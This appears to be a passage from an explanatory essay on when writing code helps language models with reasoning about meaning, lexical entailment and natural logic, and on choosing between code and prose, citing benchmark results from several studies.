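Code helped much less on tasks about meaning in BIG-Bench Extra Hard. With GPT-4o-mini, Chain of Code scored 22 percent on sarcasm and 11 percent on cartoon captions, compared with 20 and 12 percent for chain of thought. When it could also look up solved questions, Chen and Tanaka-Ishii's full system scored 38 percent on sarcasm but only 12 percent on captions. Even on word sorting, Chain of Code scored only 22 percent. Sorting takes a single call in Python, so most of the difficulty must lie in working out what to sort and by which rule. Current models score far higher on this benchmark, and the gaps between code and prose may have changed too.

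### When dividing a judgement helps

Hyperbaton asks which of two phrases has its adjectives in the usual English order, for example "small grey square cloth Japanese shoe" or "small square grey Japanese cloth shoe". A condensed version of Li and colleagues' program looks like this:

```python
rank = {"opinion": 1, "size": 2, "age": 3, "shape": 4,
        "colour": 5, "origin": 6, "material": 7, "purpose": 8}

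def score(phrase):
    adjectives = phrase.split()[:-1]
    order = [rank[adjective_type(word)] for word in adjectives]
    return sum(a < b for a, b in zip(order, order[1:]))
```

The model answers each call to `adjective_type` with a category such as "size" or "material". Python looks up each category's rank and counts the adjectives that rank lower than the next one. The phrase that starts "small grey" has the ranks 2, 5, 4, 7, 6 and scores two. The phrase that starts "small square" has the ranks 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and scores four, so the program chooses it.

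Each call to the model is an easy question, such as what kind of adjective "grey" is, and the rule for combining the answers is exact. The count can also be right despite some mistakes. If the model misclassified "cloth" as an origin, the correct phrase would still win three to two.

The high accuracy depended on Python doing the comparing. When the model simulated the whole program itself, accuracy fell from 98 to 62 percent, slightly below chain of thought. The ranking must also be known in advance. Chain of Code scored 3 percent on the Extra Hard version of the task, where the model has to infer an unfamiliar order from examples.

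Dividing a question doesn't help if the parts are as hard as the whole. One of the pronoun questions is about the sentence "The homeowner asked the inspector if the house they had purchased was structurally sound." The program replaces "they" with "the homeowner" in one copy of the sentence and with "the inspector" in another, then asks the model whether each reading is possible. If exactly one is, the program chooses it, and otherwise it answers that the sentence is ambiguous. This rule is exact too, but each call to the model requires nearly the same understanding as the original question. Chain of Code scored 71 percent with the 2022 model, one point more than a direct answer.

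In the translation error task, the model must identify which of six types of error, such as a wrong number or a missing negation, appears in an English translation of a German sentence. A program could check for each type in turn, but most of these checks require understanding both sentences, and a mistake in any check can produce the wrong answer.

Ruin Names is hard to divide usefully between Python and the model. A program can confirm that an edit changes a single letter, but it still needs a model to judge whether the result is funny, which was the original question. Li and colleagues acknowledge that code doesn't help with this task and that switching between Python and the model takes extra time and computation. The model scored about the same, 56 percent, when it simulated the entire program, so the loss probably comes from putting the question into code rather than from the interpreter.

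Zhang and colleagues tested a similar division on the classification of whole texts, such as deciding which of six emotions a message expresses. GPT-4 wrote a decision tree once for each dataset. Each branch has a short statement, and a small language model judges whether the text entails it. A tree for emotions might first separate pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones, then distinguish anger from fear. The table gives average scores on five datasets, in percent, with two different small models doing the judging:

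| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses a label without a tree | 53.8 | 53.9 |
| Tree by a human expert | 48.3 | 52.3 |
| Tree by GPT-3.5 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Tree by GPT-4 | 57.7 | 58.7 |

GPT-4's trees raised the average by 4 to 5 points, but the other trees lowered it. On emotions, RoBERTa scored 22.2 percent with the human expert's tree and 49.2 percent without a tree. A poor tree can be worse than none because one wrong choice near the top makes the right label unreachable.

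Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 write classifiers in ordinary code, with no model to judge the text. These averaged 46.5 percent and could process a whole dataset in about two seconds. They scored 69.13 percent at deciding whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, which the paper presents as matching the best methods. However, 721 of the 1,043 sentences in that validation set are acceptable, so a program that approved every sentence would get the same score.

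### Words that entail other words

Some failures involve no hard judgement at all. Suppose that Rex is a dog and that every animal needs water. Anyone can see that Rex needs water, but a theorem prover can't derive it from these two formulas:

```text
Dog(rex)
∀x (Animal(x) → NeedsWater(x))
```

First-order logic doesn't connect the predicates `Dog` and `Animal` without the premise ∀x (Dog(x) → Animal(x)). This premise expresses a lexical entailment, meaning that one word applies to everything another does. Synonyms, such as "kid" and "child", entail each other. Python doesn't connect words by meaning either, so `"kid" == "child"` is False.

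A programmer could add a table of such relations, but many words have several meanings. If an entry makes "kid" a synonym of "child", a program might conclude that a farmer with three kids, meaning young goats, has three children. An entailment can also fail when both sentences are negated. "I have a dog" entails "I have an animal", but "I don't have a dog" doesn't entail "I don't have an animal".

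In *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains*, Sadeddine and Suchanek (2025) assembled 1,409 chains of reasoning and labelled each of the 5,194 steps valid or invalid, to measure how many valid steps exact matching misses. Their checker, VANESSA, splits sentences at words like "and", "or" and "if", and keeps each remaining clause whole, as in `Alex_plays_football`. A deduction program then tests whether the conclusion follows.

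In VANESSA's purely symbolic mode, a clause in the premises supports a clause in the conclusion only if the two are identical. In its other mode, a language model judges whether one clause entails another, so `Alex_plays_football` can support `Alex_does_sports`.

The table compares both modes with LINC, which translates whole sentences into first-order logic, and with a language model that judges the steps directly. Precision is the share of approved steps that are valid, and recall is the share of valid steps that the checker approves. The FOLIO steps come from chains written by Llama 3, and the EntailmentBank steps come from a set into which the researchers had inserted false negations.

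| Checker | FOLIO: precision | Recall | EntailmentBank: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VANESSA, exact matching | 97% | 26% | 78% | 4% |
| VANESSA with Llama 3 | 81% | 64% | 76% | 69% |
| LINC with Llama 3 | 87% | 55% | 76% | 26% |
| Llama 3 alone | 74% | 89% | 67% | 99% |

FOLIO has 606 of these steps, of which about 406 are valid. The percentages imply that exact matching approved roughly 106 valid steps and 3 invalid ones. With Llama 3 judging clauses, VANESSA approved about 260 valid steps and 61 invalid ones. Exact matching therefore suits someone who needs approvals to be reliable and can check the remaining steps by hand.

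Exact matching is nearly useless on EntailmentBank. It approved only about nine steps there, so its 78 percent precision is very uncertain. The dataset deliberately varies its wording, whereas the artificial puzzles in ProofWriter repeat the same phrases, and exact matching approved 99 to 100 percent of their valid steps. Even a tiny difference in wording can prevent a step from being approved. In one of Sadeddine and Suchanek's examples, a rule applies to a game that "is selected into the Top List", but the text says the game is "in the Top List".

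When a model judges the clauses, it brings in its own knowledge. In one case, the premises were that all professional tennis players are athletes and that Djokovic is an athlete, and the conclusion was that Djokovic is a professional tennis player. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since plenty of athletes play other sports. VANESSA approved the step because the model, probably influenced by its prior knowledge of Djokovic, judged that "Djokovic is an athlete" entails the conclusion.

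The instructions to the model can also be faulty. In one example from Sadeddine and Suchanek's prompt, "Jack is unhappy" follows from "It is not true that Jack is happy". But Jack could be neither happy nor unhappy, much as the premises about Anne left open whether she was nice.

### Natural logic

Natural logic avoids a full translation into formulas by working with the words themselves. A checker lines up the parts of a claim with the matching parts of the evidence and names the relation between each pair. Strong, Aly and Vlachos (2024), in *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models*, use these relations:

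| Relation | What it means | Word in the evidence | Word in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Both apply to the same things | child | kid |
| Forward entailment | The claim's word is broader | dog | animal |
| Reverse entailment | The claim's word is narrower | animal | dog |
| Negation | They never overlap and together cover everything | human | non-human |
| Alternation | They never overlap but leave other things out | cat | dog |
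| Independence | None of the above | small | brown |

A simple set of rules turns the relations into a verdict. Evidence that Ana owns a dog supports the claim that she owns an animal. Evidence only that she owns an animal doesn't settle whether she owns a dog. Words like "no" reverse the direction, so "Ana owns no animal" supports "Ana owns no dog". The relations capture the kind of inference that failed with Rex, without a separate premise for every pair of words.

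A language model still has to identify the relations. Zero-NatVer, the system by Strong and colleagues, prompts the model with ten yes-or-no questions about each possible relation, such as whether one phrase is a paraphrase of the other, and combines the answers. On four sets of English claims, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Zero-NatVer averaged 59.9 percent, compared with 51.0 percent for the best earlier natural-logic system and 62.7 percent for asking the model directly for a verdict. Asking directly did better on claims about climate and public health, and Zero-NatVer did slightly better on the other two sets.

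Zero-NatVer adds a record that a reader can check one pair at a time. Many people can judge whether "dog" entails "animal" without knowing any logic. The approach is less suited to numbers. If a claim is that one work "was published before" another, the system may match that phrase with two years, and the fragments alone no longer show which work came first. Zero-NatVer therefore passes along a hint from the model that was given the full text, whereas a Python program could compare the years.

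### Choosing between code and prose

Since code suits some questions and text suits others, a system could choose between them for each question, as per-instance program synthesis does. Chen and colleagues compared ten ways of steering models between code and text, on 14 tasks with six models, and no method was best in every case. GPT-4o did better with code on questions about letters, but on questions about dates it scored 88 percent with text and 64 percent with code.

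Models were often bad at choosing when to use code. When GPT-4o could use OpenAI's Code Interpreter, it multiplied small numbers in text and very large ones in code, both correctly. It made mistakes on numbers in between, where it used text too often. The weaker GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini used code more readily and got every multiplication right.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods by dividing each score by the best score any method achieved on the same task, then averaging. Across the six models, always using text averaged 73.9 percent and always using code averaged 77.2 percent. Having the model rate its confidence in each approach and use the higher-rated one averaged only 69.4 percent. The best method, at 79.5 percent, had the model answer in both ways and then combine the answers, which takes more computation. But the researchers chose only tasks that code can solve in principle,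 so their results don't show how well a model would recognise that a question about humour is better answered in prose.

In *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of tasks. Their system, CodeAdapt, lets a model switch between prose and code for up to ten turns. The model first attempts five practice problems several times each. The system then tests which successful attempts, shown as examples, best help the model solve the other practice problems, and puts the top two in the prompt.

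The table shows averages over four models. Three tasks depend on language: answering questions about a story, listing words that differ as much as possible in meaning, and correcting typos. In the fourth, Collie, the model must write text that meets exact constraints. The last column is for related models that had extra training to reason at length in prose.

| Task | Prose | Code allowed, no examples | CodeAdapt | Reasoning models |
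|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | 56.2 | 48.9 | 62.8 | 53.7 |
| Diverse words | 76.1 | 73.8 | 83.9 | 75.9 |
| Typos | 52.3 | 46.9 | 70.2 | 57.8 |
| Collie | 26.5 | 41.9 | 53.6 | 39.5 |

Merely allowing code lowered the scores on all three language tasks, while CodeAdapt raised them. The examples account for part of this gain. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, adding examples of ordinary prose reasoning raised the score on typos from 52.9 to 82.2 percent, above CodeAdapt's 72.4. With DeepSeek V3, CodeAdapt scored higher, at 80.4 percent compared with 66.2 for prose examples.

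With CodeAdapt, Gemini also used little code on tasks about meaning. Zhang and colleagues report that about 80 percent of its reasoning on logic puzzles was in code, compared with about 10 percent on the task about diverse words. It rarely used code on the story questions, so running programs can hardly explain its improvement there.

Collie shows the most useful division of labor between the model and the program. One problem requires a paragraph of four sentences, each ending with a given word. The model writes a draft in prose, runs a short program that compares the last word of each sentence with the given one, and revises the draft if any differ. The model must judge whether the paragraph makes sense, because the program checks only the last words and would accept nonsense that ended correctly.
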